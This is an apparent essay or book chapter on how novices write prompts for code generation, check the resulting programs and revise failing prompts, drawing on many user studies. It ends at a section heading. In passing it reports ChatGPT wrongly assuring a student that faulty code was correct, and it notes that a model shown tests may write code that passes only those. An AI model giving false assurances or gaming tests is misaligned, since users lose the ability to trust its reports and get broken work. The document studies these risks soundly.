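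Translating a prompt into English doesn't reliably help. In *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. Scores in the best and worst languages differed by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points, depending on the type of model and the set of problems. Translation improved results on two of the three sets. On the third, from the contest site AtCoder, translating into English raised the scores of open models by 3.2 points but lowered those of closed models by 5.3. AtCoder's problems are longer and often told as stories, which Tokumasu and colleagues suspect affects how well translation works.

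Experts wrote the problems in both studies. In *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier*, Prather, Leinonen and colleagues (2024) asked students to write their own prompts in their native languages. Among prompts written almost entirely in the native language, 5% of the Arabic, 15% of the Chinese and 18% of the Portuguese ones produced a working program. The groups differed too much for these figures to show how well the model handled each language. The students writing in Chinese were postgraduates, the others were undergraduates, and only the Arabic speakers generated Java instead of Python. Students who keep retrying after failures also lower the success rate per prompt, and the Arabic speakers submitted more than 1,100 prompts.

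Despite the low rates, most of the students who tried a problem eventually solved it. Many Arabic and Chinese speakers said they could express themselves more easily in their own language but thought the model understood English better. The Portuguese speakers mostly found the task easy and rarely mentioned this trade-off.

One Chinese speaker used English for a different reason. They said that writing in their native language was so easy that they left things out, and that English made them slow down and organise what they wanted to say. This is only one person's account, but it fits the evidence that missing information causes more problems than imperfect wording.

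For most people, the best choice is probably the language in which they can describe their requirements most completely, at least if the model handles it well. Names that the program has to match, such as column headings, should stay exactly as they are. For example, translators working with Afrin and colleagues had to correct GPT-4 when it translated "key", meaning a key in a Python dictionary, into the Spanish "clave".

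### Dijkstra's objection

Some computer scientists doubted long ago that ordinary language could ever suit programming. In the best-known objection, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Edsger Dijkstra (1979) argued that people who find programming hard wrongly blame its formal notation. He thought the notation makes the work easier, because a few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language.

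He supported this with the history of mathematics. Greek mathematics stalled, he claimed, because it relied on words and pictures, and the modern civilised world could emerge only because people such as Descartes and Leibniz designed formal symbols. He also denied that a machine which understood ordinary language would necessarily save people work, since communicating takes effort too, and a bad way of doing it can make more work for both the person and the machine. He suspected that such machines would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

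The usual reply is that people don't need every sentence to be precise. A listener who knows the situation can ignore harmless mistakes and fill in what the speaker obviously meant. If something important is still unclear, the two can sort it out in conversation. On this view, the first message doesn't have to supply all the precision.

Dijkstra overestimated how hard these machines would be to use for small, conventional tasks. Most of the non-programmers who tried the ampersand problem needed only a short phrase, and nearly all the first-year students in Auckland solved their easier tasks by chatting with a small model. In the substitution experiment, models also often understood loose terms as the students meant them.

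But he was right that ordinary language makes mistakes easy to miss. A misspelled command usually stops a Python program with an error message, while a misleading phrase in an English prompt usually produces a program that runs. The code for the planets ran and returned a number, and the average for Acaba's missions looked like any other figure in the column. Liu and colleagues point out that older systems often failed to interpret an unsuitable request, while a language model may interpret it in a way the user can't see.

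Formal notation would not have prevented most of the students' failures, though. Someone who forgets that a bill needs rounding can leave the rounding out of a Python program as easily as out of a prompt, and the program will still run. Writing code does make people choose some things explicitly, such as whether to return a result or print it, but they can still overlook the possibility that two members are called Ann Lee.

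The reply has a similar weakness, because the person can add a club's private rule during the conversation only if they or the model notice that it is missing.

Dijkstra also guessed that if people had only ever been able to instruct computers in ordinary language, they might have needed a few thousand years to arrive at a well-defined formal system. Something like this happened on a small scale in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. After seeing a few restated requests, people began to write in fixed phrases such as "select rows where" and "create a column", and one compared the result to SQL, a formal language for querying databases. They picked this up within about an hour, but they had a head start, because the system had derived those phrases from Python code.

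## Checking whether the generated program is right

A detail missing from a prompt does harm mainly when the model guesses it wrong and the person accepts the program and starts to rely on it without noticing. Someone who spots the wrong guess can add a sentence to the prompt and try again.

Whether novices notice that the model has guessed a missing detail wrongly depends on why they left it out. Someone who thought the detail too obvious to mention will probably spot the wrong guess. Someone who never thought about the detail has no reason to look for it when checking the result, and someone who misunderstood the task will check the program against the same misunderstanding.

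Overlooked details are therefore more dangerous than the model's error rate suggests. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gets 2% of the details stated in a prompt wrong, and 20% of the details the person never thought of. The person then catches 90% of the errors in stated details but only 10% of those in overlooked ones. Errors remain in 0.2% of the stated details (0.02 × 0.1) and 18% of the overlooked ones (0.2 × 0.9). The model was ten times as likely to get an overlooked detail wrong as a stated one, but after the person's check, an overlooked detail is 90 times as likely to be wrong.

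### A program that passes the obvious test

The club secretary's prompt asked the model to treat two entries as duplicates if the name and email address both match, ignoring capitals, and to keep the entry with the most recent payment. Suppose the model returns a program that joins each name to its email address and converts the result to lowercase. When two entries produce the same text, the program keeps the one with the later payment date. Dates in the list start with the day, as in 01/09/2026 for 1 September, and the program compares them as text, one character at a time.

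| Entries in the list | What the secretary wants | What the program keeps |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann Lee" and "ann lee", same email address, paid 01/03/2026 and 01/09/2026 | The September entry | The September entry |
| Ann Lee twice, same email address, paid 28/02/2026 and 01/09/2026 | The September entry | The February entry |
| Two different members called Ann Lee, neither with an email address | Both entries | One entry |

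The program passes the obvious test, in which a name appears twice, once without capitals. But it compares the dates correctly in that test only because both payments were made on the first of the month. It would treat a payment on 28 February as later than one on 1 March, because it compares the dates as text, starting with the day, and the "2" in "28" comes after the "0" in "01".

The February result is a coding error, since the prompt clearly asked for the most recent payment. The member is missing because the prompt didn't cover blank email addresses. The program runs without an error message in all three cases, and on the club's full list it would return a somewhat shorter list, as the secretary expected.

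### What each kind of check can reveal

Running the program once exposes crashes, missing buttons and plainly absurd results, but it is little help in finding errors in results that look reasonable, such as a list missing one member.

Trying edge cases means entering unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a tie, and comparing the output with an answer worked out by hand. This requires no programming knowledge, but it only reveals faults on inputs the person thinks to try. Testing with real data can partly make up for this, because the club's own list contains blank email addresses whether or not the secretary has thought about them. The secretary could also have the program list every entry it removed, since noticing that Ann Lee was wrongly removed is much easier than predicting that she might be.

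A person who writes the inputs and answers down as test cases can repeat the check after every change, in case the change broke something that used to work. A model can also propose test cases, but these may contain its own errors about what the program should do. If the model can see the tests, it may write code that passes only those.

Even good tests miss faults. Giacaman and colleagues measured the tests for their Java exercises by planting small faults in the correct solutions. The tests ran at least 97% of the lines in each solution but detected only 73% to 84% of the planted faults. Some of the undetected faults may not have changed what the program did, so the true detection rate was probably a little higher. But experts wrote these tests for short programs with a known solution, and a novice's tests for a whole application will miss more.

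Of these checks, only reading the code can show what a program would do with inputs nobody has tried. Someone who understood the secretary's program could see that it joins names to email addresses, and might then wonder how it handles blanks. This check isn't available to people who can't read code.

Novices can ask a model to explain the code instead. A plain-language explanation can expose a misreading, as when a participant in the spreadsheet experiment saw that the system had counted the Super Bowl's host cities instead of its winners. But the explanation can also be wrong, or too general to reveal the fault. For example, a model might summarize the secretary's program as "The program removes duplicate members and keeps the latest payment", which would hide both problems.

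Asking a model whether the code is correct is also unreliable. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models were more likely to overrate code written by models than code written by people. When a model approved a faulty function, it was most often (37% of cases) because it had missed wrong behaviour, such as a function not checking for missing values when the description explicitly required it. Newer models are probably better at comparing code with a description. But if the description doesn't mention blank email addresses, a program that mishandles them can still pass the comparison.

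### How well beginners read generated code

In the largest study of beginners' prompts, Nguyen and colleagues showed students the test results before asking them whether the generated code was correct, so the students' answers don't show how well beginners judge programs.

In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well beginners could predict what generated code does. The participants were 32 students at Northeastern University who had completed one introductory Python course and no later one. In each of five tasks, participants read another student's description of a function and one example, then predicted what the function should return for three inputs. They then saw code written by Code Llama, an open model from Meta, and predicted what that code would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the programs were wrong, and the researchers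 warned participants that the code might have bugs.

Students got all three predictions right from the description in 59% of the 160 tasks, but from the code in only 32.5%. When students understood the description, they still failed to predict the code's output 58% of the time, compared with 82% when they did not. They did significantly worse on faulty programs than on correct ones.

One function, `reverseWords`, should spell each word in a list backwards and then sort the list. Given ["tar", "bat"], it should return ["rat", "tab"]. A faulty version reverses the words, sorts them, and then reverses them again, so it returns ["tar", "bat"]. Each line looks sensible and the comments accurately describe each step, so a reader has to notice that the last step should not be there.

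Many students couldn't follow individual lines of the code. Eighteen of the 32 mentioned unfamiliar Python features, such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. One wrote, "I have never seen two colons used like that before." Thirteen mentioned library functions they didn't know. The model tended to write compact code in the style of experienced programmers, while introductory courses teach longer, more explicit forms.

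Students also tended to assume that the code worked. At least once, 29 of the 32 gave the same answer for the code as for the description, even though the code returned something else. Only three said they had made this assumption. Zi and colleagues attribute the assumption to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement. Misreading the code could produce the same answers, so some of the 29 may have looked for a fault and missed it.

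Predicting a program's output is different from deciding whether the program is right. Half of the students (16) said they had come across a program they thought was wrong but whose output they couldn't work out, and ten of them could point to where it departed from the description. The 32.5% may therefore understate their ability to spot a bad program. Scores on correct programs may instead be too high, because a student who ignored the code and repeated their first answers would have received full marks if those answers were right.

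Zi and colleagues found that students' success was not significantly linked to how often they used language models or to whether the code had comments. Three-quarters of the students already used language models for coding. Students who had not grown up with English were worse at predicting results from the description, but not detectably worse at predicting them from the code.

More training does not remove the difficulty. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short Java program themselves and produced another by chatting with a model. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and asked participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on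 the model and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well. People who vibe code always work this way, and have no code they wrote themselves.

Someone also has to judge whether the tests and other checks a model writes are correct. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged whether generated assertions were correct. An assertion is a statement of something that must be true when the program runs, such as "the result is never longer than the original list". The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct and 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they reported similar confidence in both cases. A novice who accepts a model's checks without understanding them is unlikely to do better.

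### Accepting code that is wrong

In April 2022, Prather, Reeves and colleagues observed 19 students near the end of their first programming course (*It's Weird that it Knows What I Want*, 2023). The students had 30 minutes to write part of the game Minesweeper with GitHub Copilot, which none of them had used before. Thirteen accepted a suggestion and then deleted it unchanged, which suggests they had not read it carefully first. One student accepted many suggestions that could not help solve the problem, and remarked that Copilot seemed to be "generating what I'm thinking". Another spent several minutes accepting code while talking as if Copilot would also check whether the program was correct.

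Generated code sometimes helped students notice what they had missed. One student saw a suggestion that handled a case they had not considered, and realised they needed to think about it. Here the model supplied the missing requirement, whereas the usual danger is that it does not. The suggestion helped only because the student could read enough of it to recognise the case.

*The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024), a later study by several of the same researchers, used eye tracking to follow 21 students in a first C++ course. The students could use both Copilot and ChatGPT. Their program had to read numbers until the user entered zero, then report whether more of the numbers were positive or negative.

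A wrong program can pass an obvious check. One student was working from a sample input that had four numbers before the zero. Copilot suggested separate variables, such as `num1` and `num2`, and the student kept four of them, guessing that there would always be four entries. After tidying the code, the student said "That looks like that's it!", tried the program on the sample inputs and submitted it. It passed one of the course's 25 tests. Outside a course, the student would have had no sign that the program still needed work.

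Another student asked ChatGPT about a program that still counted incorrectly. The reply began, "Your updated code looks correct." The student knew this was wrong only because they had run the program and seen the wrong count. When they insisted that the program was not counting negative numbers, ChatGPT traced the fault to counters that had no starting value.

Of the 21 students, 20 produced a working program. But ten had struggled badly, and the researchers thought most of these ten left believing they understood more than they did. One who had copied most of the solution from ChatGPT asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" In an earlier version of the study without AI tools, 11 of 31 students ran out of time, and all 11 knew they could not solve the problem.

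Nine of the ten students who struggled still ended with a correct program, so their false confidence was mostly about their own ability. But someone who overrates their understanding sees less reason to check carefully next time. The evidence comes from a few students at one small university, and the tools they used are now several generations old. Better models make fewer mistakes of the kind these students accepted, which also means people get fewer reminders to check.

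### Knowing the risks without being able to check

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code. A third had no programming training, a third had taken courses or made small projects, and a third had professional or academic experience. The table gives each group's median answer to some of the survey's statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

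| Statement | No training | Some training | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe-coded programs are useful as quick prototypes but often flawed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

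All three groups were about equally aware that generated code can be fragile or have hidden problems, but they differed in what they could do about it. People without training were the most likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code. They were also the only group in which anyone said they never check code before using it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check it.

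The groups gave similar answers about testing or reviewing code carefully, but they may have meant different things. A professional may have been thinking of reading the code and running a set of tests, while someone without training may have been thinking of clicking through the application.

Practice seems to matter more than professional status. When Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they coded without AI, the experience groups no longer differed reliably. People who did more coding without AI checked generated code more often and were less likely to respond to an error by prompting again. Nearly half of the untrained group never coded without AI, so they had little chance to get this practice.

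The differences were small, and all the answers were self-reported. Fawzy and colleagues call the pattern a "perception–action gap" and present it as a hypothesis for studies of actual behaviour to test. Their questions about quality were also general, so a person could agree that generated code is often flawed without knowing that it might let strangers read their customers' addresses.

Students who can read code also find checking laborious. Giacaman and colleagues analysed 1,158 written reflections from their Copilot exercise, and 57% mentioned the burden of verifying the code. One student wrote, "I had to keep checking the output and fix mistakes." Ninety-nine students said checking could use up some of the time that Copilot saved. The assignment asked about the tool's limitations and dangers, which probably raised these numbers. But these second-year students had a picture of the finished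 program and a complete set of tests, which someone building an application at home doesn't have.

### How professionals supervise agents

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with coding agents and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience. Each of the 13 supervised the design, the code or both. The nine who were working in their own area of expertise carefully reviewed every change the agent made.

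The developers also limited how much could go wrong at once. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. One wrote a detailed prompt with three steps and told the agent to do only the first. Another had the agent write tests for every change. Some kept earlier versions of the code so they could undo the agent's work. About two-thirds of the survey respondents said their own expertise was critical to using agents well.

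The behaviour of three developers working on unfamiliar tasks is more relevant to novices. They watched the agent's decisions and tested what the program did, but did not necessarily read the code. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software, and one used a debugger, a tool for following a program as it runs, to track down a fault. The developers still knew where to look because they had years of experience of how programs go wrong.

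The title of the study by Huang and colleagues claims too much. One of their survey respondents thought small prototypes could be vibe coded efficiently. Many of the professionals surveyed by Fawzy and colleagues vibe coded, and fewer than half of them always checked the result. Fawzy and colleagues deliberately recruited people who vibe code, while Huang and colleagues found most of the developers they watched through personal contacts. People may also be more careful when a researcher is watching.

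Novices can copy some of these habits. They can request one change at a time, try it before asking for the next, and keep a copy of the last working version. If a new fault appears, they at least know which request introduced it. But they can't review every change as the professionals did to catch faults that don't show when the program runs.

### Faults in finished applications

The best measurements of later problems concern security. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined 1,186 vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit) in vibe-coded applications that people had put online. It found at least one in 91% of the applications, and about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were critical or high in severity. These figures don't measure break-ins or lost data, and they cover vibe-coded applications in general, not only those made by novices.

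The serious faults were concentrated in three areas. Broken access control lets users see or change things they should not. Authentication failures let people in without properly checking who they are. Injection lets an attacker type text into a form and have the program run that text as a command.

Some of these faults come from missing requirements. Some clubs share members' addresses, so if a club's application shows every member's address to every other member, the model may have guessed wrong about a rule that the secretary never stated. Injection is an ordinary coding error, because nobody wants strangers to run commands on their computer and a competent programmer prevents it without being asked. Access control faults can be either kind. The club decides whether the treasurer may edit payment records, but any programmer should know to prevent strangers from editing them.

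The study attributes the faults to security requirements that were forgotten during coding, set aside to get features working, or never identified. Agents often identified a risk and still delivered insecure code, so lack of information can't explain all the faults. Better prompts and better software around the model reduced the risks somewhat but did not eliminate them.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* found a similar mixture in a much smaller check, which ran an automated security scanner on seven early vibe-coded prototypes. The problems included missing authentication checks, which an explicit requirement might have prevented, and several kinds of injection. Some programs also had passwords or other secrets written directly into the code. Seven prototypes and one scanner are too few to show how common each fault is.

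Normal use reveals almost none of this. The secretary logs in, sees the right members and concludes that the application works, but the same page may also open for someone who has not logged in. A novice can check for that by opening the page's address while logged out, and can also log in as an ordinary member and try to change someone else's record. Neither test would reveal an injection fault or a password in the code. Finding those takes a security scanner or someone who can read the program, so an application that holds other people's data needs one or the other before it goes online.

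## Revising the prompt after a failure

Once a check exposes a fault, the person has to decide what to change. The prompt may lack a detail or state it ambiguously. The model may have failed to follow a clear instruction, or it may have produced a bad program by chance from a prompt that usually works. Each cause needs a different response, and a failed check alone doesn't show which one produced the fault.

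After a failure, a novice can start by checking whether any sentence in the prompt rules out the wrong result. The club secretary would find nothing about the blank email addresses that led the program to delete one Ann Lee. But the secretary did ask for the most recent payment, so the program's mistake with the dates has a different cause.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Nothing in the prompt rules out the wrong result | Add the detail |
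| Ambiguous wording | A sentence covers the case, but the program fits another reading of it | Replace the sentence and add an example |
| Instruction not followed | A sentence covers the case, and no sensible reading of it fits the program | Report the case with the right answer, or ask for less at once |
| Chance | The same prompt, run again from the start, often gives a program that works | Keep the prompt and use a program that passes the tests |

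Novices can find ambiguous wording by starting from the wrong result and asking which sentence in the prompt could have led to it. If a program cuts digits off a bill instead of rounding it, and the prompt said "shorten", that word is a likely cause.

To check whether the failure was due to chance, the person can run the same prompt a few more times in new conversations. If a prompt works 80% of the time and the runs are independent, three new runs will all fail less than 1% of the time ($0.2^3$). If it works 20% of the time, they will all fail 51% of the time ($0.8^3$). Three more failures are good evidence that the prompt needs work, but they don't show what is wrong with it. A success doesn't prove that the prompt is complete, since the model may have filled in a missing detail correctly by chance.

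### Instructions the model doesn't follow

Adding detail does little good when the prompt already contains the instruction the model failed to follow. In an example from *Intent Coding* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the prompt asked for a list of 41 whole numbers, none smaller than a given number `n`. The model CodeLlama wrote a program that works when `n` is 1. When `n` is 2, the program returns a 2 followed by 41 ones, so the list is one number too long and every number after the first is too small.

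In another case, DeepSeek-Coder had to write a function that checks whether a number is the sum of exactly four positive even numbers. The prompt included three examples, in which 4 and 6 should give "false" and 8 should give "true". The generated program tried all positive whole numbers instead of only even ones, so it got two of the examples wrong by accepting 4, as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, and 6, as 1 + 1 + 1 + 3.

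Fang and colleagues looked at the model's scores for the number at which the program should start counting. With the request hidden, the wrong number, 1, scored 0.419 and the correct number, 2, scored 0.242. With the request visible, 1 scored 0.407 and 2 scored 0.359. The request moved the model towards the correct answer, but 1 still scored higher, so the model still wrote 1.

They then tested models on short requests that combined simple constraints, such as the type of number and the length of the list. DeepSeek-Coder satisfied every constraint in 93% of requests with two constraints and 23% of those with four. When they amplified the request's effect on the model's scores, its accuracy in their main comparison rose from 23% to 39% with the same prompts, so many of the failed programs had come from prompts that contained enough information.

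People using ordinary chat tools can't adjust a model's scores this way. The models were also small and are now old, and current ones should handle four constraints this simple much better. But the earlier results on prompts with eight or more constraints suggest that a long enough list can still cause the same problem. A person who suspects this can ask for the neglected requirement on its own and see whether the model meets it.

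### Reading the effect of an edit

People naturally judge an edit by what the model returns next, which can mislead them. In the sessions with Codex, 72 of the 120 students edited a prompt and got the same function back. Nguyen and colleagues counted 104 such submissions, on 36 of the 48 problems. Students gave up 340 times in all, and in 70 of those cases Codex had repeated its code after an edit. One student, whose best description still wasn't working, said, "I had no idea where to go from there."

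When an edited prompt produces the same code, the edit may have repeated information already in the prompt or added a detail the model had guessed correctly. Rewording the same sentence again is unlikely to help, so the next edit should address a different detail.

Getting different code after editing a prompt doesn't prove that the edit caused the change, because Codex usually returned a different function even when students resubmitted an unchanged prompt. If a prompt works 20% of the time, one meaningless edit in five will, on average, appear to fix it. The student may then conclude that a particular word fixed the prompt and use it on the next problem.

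When the students described how they edited prompts, 48 mentioned adding detail, four mentioned removing it, and three mentioned running the prompt again. On the 282 problems that students solved after more than one attempt, the final edit added an average of only about five words.

### Going round in cycles

Lucchetti and colleagues traced how students moved from one failure to the next. They grouped prompts whose programs gave the same test results. A cycle occurs when an edit to the prompt brings back a failure the student has already seen.

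The student who wrote four prompts for `total_bill` without mentioning rounding got into a cycle this way. The third prompt added detail about the grocery list, which earlier prompts had already described well, and brought back an earlier failure. The student gave up after the fourth prompt, though many others who reached the same point went on to solve the problem.

Students who entered a cycle eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who didn't. When a cycle had more than three edges (links between prompts and results in the researchers' graph), the success rate fell to 14%. These figures exaggerate the harm that cycles do, because a student who succeeds on the first attempt has no chance to enter a cycle, and hard problems produce both more cycles and more failures.

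The edits are better evidence of what went wrong. About 90% of the edits in cycles involved prompts with missing clues, yet 75% added no new clue. Some of these edits added or removed detail in an existing clue, but just over half of them changed nothing of substance.

Students broke out of cycles in 44 cases, 20 of them after adding detail to an existing clue and 13 after adding a new clue. Only seven followed trivial edits. Adding detail worked less well when a prompt contained fewer than half the clues; changing the detail in the existing ones then led to success only 11% of the time.

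Students in Giacaman and colleagues' Copilot exercise rarely reworded their comments. The researchers compared the comments in each submission with those in the one before. Over the first ten attempts, light edits, heavy edits and complete rewrites made up only 4.4% of the comment records. Unchanged comments made up 48.4%, and new ones, including all the comments in first submissions, made up 41.3%. Students made most of their larger changes to comments that covered several steps.

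This low rate doesn't show that students can safely avoid rewriting, because nearly all of them were going to succeed with the finished code in front of them, and the records missed any comment they rewrote in the editor before submitting. Some still ran into repeated code, and one complained that Copilot "doesn't offer other options despite changing the description".

### Correcting a program in conversation

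In a chat, a correction can be much shorter than the original request, because the model also receives the earlier messages. The Auckland student who forgot to name the function `foo` had an easy correction to make. The first message asked for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and its length, checks every number, and returns the sum of the even ones. GPT-4o mini wrote a function that did this correctly but named it `sum_even_numbers`. The program failed because the tests required a function named `foo`.

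A short second message asking for the new name fixed this. The student could find the fault quickly because the name in the diagram differed from the one in the first line of the code. Someone who saw only that the tests had failed might have rewritten the description of even numbers, which was already fine.

Pădurean and colleagues analysed 174 students' accounts of what they did on the harder tasks. Students could look at the diagram, the generated code or the failed tests to find out what had gone wrong. Most often, they clarified their request or added detail. Many also went back to the diagram, but fewer mentioned studying the test results or tracing the code.

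The students who used Codex divided their attention differently. Thirty said they looked first at the tests and 29 at the code, while only seven mentioned rereading the problem. Their screen highlighted the failed examples, which may explain some of the difference. All these figures come from what students remembered or chose to report.

None of this shows which source is the most useful. In the Auckland study, only one strategy, writing code in the prompt, correlated significantly with the number of harder tasks solved. The correlation was 0.20 and only 12 students had used the strategy, so the result may reflect chance or those students' better programming skills.

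One student deliberately resubmitted the same request and compared the resulting programs. The differences gave the student "an idea of what the AI wasn't understanding". This is a good use of random variation, because the prompt probably leaves out details where the programs differ. Comparing programs won't reveal a missing detail that the model guesses wrong in the same way every time.

### Pasting in the error

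Vibe coders also commonly paste an error message into the chat, accept the new code, and repeat until the program runs. A few of the Auckland students did something similar with failed tests. One pasted in the inputs, the expected outputs and the actual outputs, and found the model could mostly fix the program "with ease".

That student's message included the expected output, which an error message normally doesn't. The expected output is a worked example, so it can supply a rule that the prompt left out. A crash message shows where the program stopped, which may be all the model needs to fix a coding error, but it doesn't show what the person wanted. Many agents now run the code and read crash messages themselves, so the faults left for the person are more often those that produce wrong results without an error message.

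The secretary's program never produces an error message, so to get a useful correction, the secretary has to describe the error by giving the two entries for Ann Lee and saying which one the program kept and which it should have kept. Stating the general rule also helps, because a model can make one example work and leave the same fault in every other case.

If the same error comes back after someone has pasted it twice, pasting it again gives the model no new information except that another attempt failed. The person is then in much the same position as the students who kept rewording their prompts.

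### How conversations go wrong

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how models perform when they receive the requirements a little at a time. They split complete task instructions into small pieces. The first piece gave the general aim, and a second model, playing the user, then revealed at most one further piece per message. By the end, the model being tested had received everything in the original instruction.

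Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On the Python tasks, the models averaged 72% with the original instruction and 51% when the details arrived in pieces across several messages. GPT-4o mini, the model the Auckland students used, fell from 76% to 50%. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, the Python average was 66%, so most of the loss came from spreading out the information rather than rewording it.

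The models often wrote a complete answer before they had enough information, and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too much on that answer when new details arrived, and tended to make too little use of details from the middle of the conversation. Across all six tasks, a model's best conversations were only somewhat worse than its best single-turn answers, but the gap between its best and worst results more than doubled in conversation. A conversation that is going badly may therefore just be unlucky, which is a reason to start again.

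Spreading a request over several messages doesn't always cause this trouble. Models translating a document did about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, because each new pair left the earlier translation intact. Laban and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a new detail changes the whole solution. This may also explain why *SWE-IF* found that models followed more coding instructions when the instructions arrived over several turns. Adding a print button later is probably safe, but a late change to what counts as a duplicate can affect the entire program.

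Unlike novices, the simulated users always supplied every detail, and their job was to reveal the next one, not to test a program and report its faults. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) also objects that the original experiment revealed details in a random order, so a message could change something the user hadn't yet defined. Its own tests used a logical order.

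Newer models still do worse when the details arrive over several turns. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models. Averaged over six kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. On code, the loss depended heavily on the model.

*FronTalk* (2026) found a larger loss for Claude Sonnet 4 on requests for websites, which are closer to what people build by vibe coding. The model scored 76.1 when it received everything in one turn and 42.0 over many turns. Stricter limits on reply length raised the multi-turn score to 47.8. Claude Opus 4.8 lost much less in *ToolTurns* (2026), falling from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. But those conversations involved using tools instead of programming, and how the benchmark graded follow-ups may explain some of the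 drop.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that leading models sometimes treat earlier statements in a conversation as current when they no longer apply. If the secretary first asks for an alphabetical list and later decides to keep the original order, the first request remains in the conversation and may still affect the program.

### Continuing, restarting or editing by hand

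Laban and colleagues also tested ways of repairing a conversation, on tasks involving Python code, database queries, school mathematics and commands for other software. The table gives the average scores.

| How the model received the details | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, with each message repeating the earlier details | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, then all of them again in a last message | 66.5 | 76.6 |
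| All in one message, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

Repeating the requirements in the same conversation helped, but not as much as giving them all in a new one. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then starting a new conversation with the result. The user should check this summary before using it, because it may list the model's assumptions as requirements.

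A restart also throws away the model's earlier code, which can be a mistake. Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last answer again. This raised scores slightly on average, but lowered the score on code by 13.3 points. They also removed one reply at a time from 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these conversations, at least one of the removals improved the result, but the harmful replies weren't reliably the latest or the earliest.

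That experiment suggests that a model's earlier code can be worth keeping. It isn't evidence against restarting with a complete prompt, since the user's requirements were still scattered over several messages. The experiment also shows why the old messages can't simply be copied into a new conversation. An instruction such as "Change the name to `foo`" makes little sense without the function it refers to.

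The Auckland students did restart their conversations, and among those whose first prompt failed, the average number of conversations ranged from 1.5 on counting negative numbers to 2.5 on binary addition. They chose when to restart, probably when they were struggling, so comparing students who restarted with those who didn't wouldn't show whether restarting helped.

They couldn't edit the code by hand, and some wished they could. Pădurean and others later studied students who could both prompt and edit the code. According to Giacaman and colleagues' summary, these students often prompted for a first solution and then switched to short rounds of editing and running the code. They edited more by hand as the tasks became more complex.

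Huang and colleagues watched nine experienced developers working in their own area of expertise. Five corrected the agent's code by prompting it again, one of them to "keep everything in the chat context". The other four edited the code themselves, and one said this saved having to explain everything again later.

Hand editing makes sense for novices when the change is small and they can see exactly where it goes, such as a misspelled heading or the name of a function. Someone who can't read code should leave the secretary's date comparison to the model. After any manual edit, the person should give the model the current file and add the requirement to their prompt, or the next version may bring back the old fault.

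### A revision procedure

The following steps combine these findings, though nobody has tested them as a whole with novices.

1. Write down the input, what the program did and what it should have done. Check the expected answer against the original task, in case the mistake is there.
2. Look for the sentence in the prompt that rules out the wrong result. If there isn't one, add it. If it has two readings, replace it and give an example. If it is clear, send the model the failed case and the right answer.
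3. Change one requirement at a time, keep the last working version, and rerun the earlier tests as well as the one that failed.
4. If the same failure returns, don't reword the same sentence. Add a fact or an example that the prompt doesn't yet contain.

A reasonable rule is to start a new conversation when the same failure persists after two informative corrections, or when an important earlier instruction no longer applies. The limit of two is a judgement, not a measured threshold. It allows for one bad reply without filling the conversation with failed attempts. If a new conversation with a complete prompt produces the same failure, another restart is unlikely to help, and the person should look for a missing detail or ask someone who can read the code.

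The new prompt should state every current requirement in full and leave out any that the person has dropped. If most of the program works, the person can attach the latest good version and describe what is still wrong with it. The secretary's new prompt would repeat the whole of the old one and add these sentences:

> Two blank email addresses do not count as a match. Dates start with the day, so 01/09/2026 is 1 September and is later than 28/02/2026.

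## Having the model ask questions or propose tests

The club secretary added a rule about blank email addresses only after a program deleted one of the two members called Ann Lee. If the system had asked about blank addresses first, the secretary wouldn't have needed to think of the case alone or discover it from the program's mistake. A system can ask such a question in words, show an example result and ask whether it is right, or draft a fuller description for the person to approve. Each method lets the person react to a specific proposal, which is usually easier than listing every requirement from memory.

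### Choosing between programs with tests

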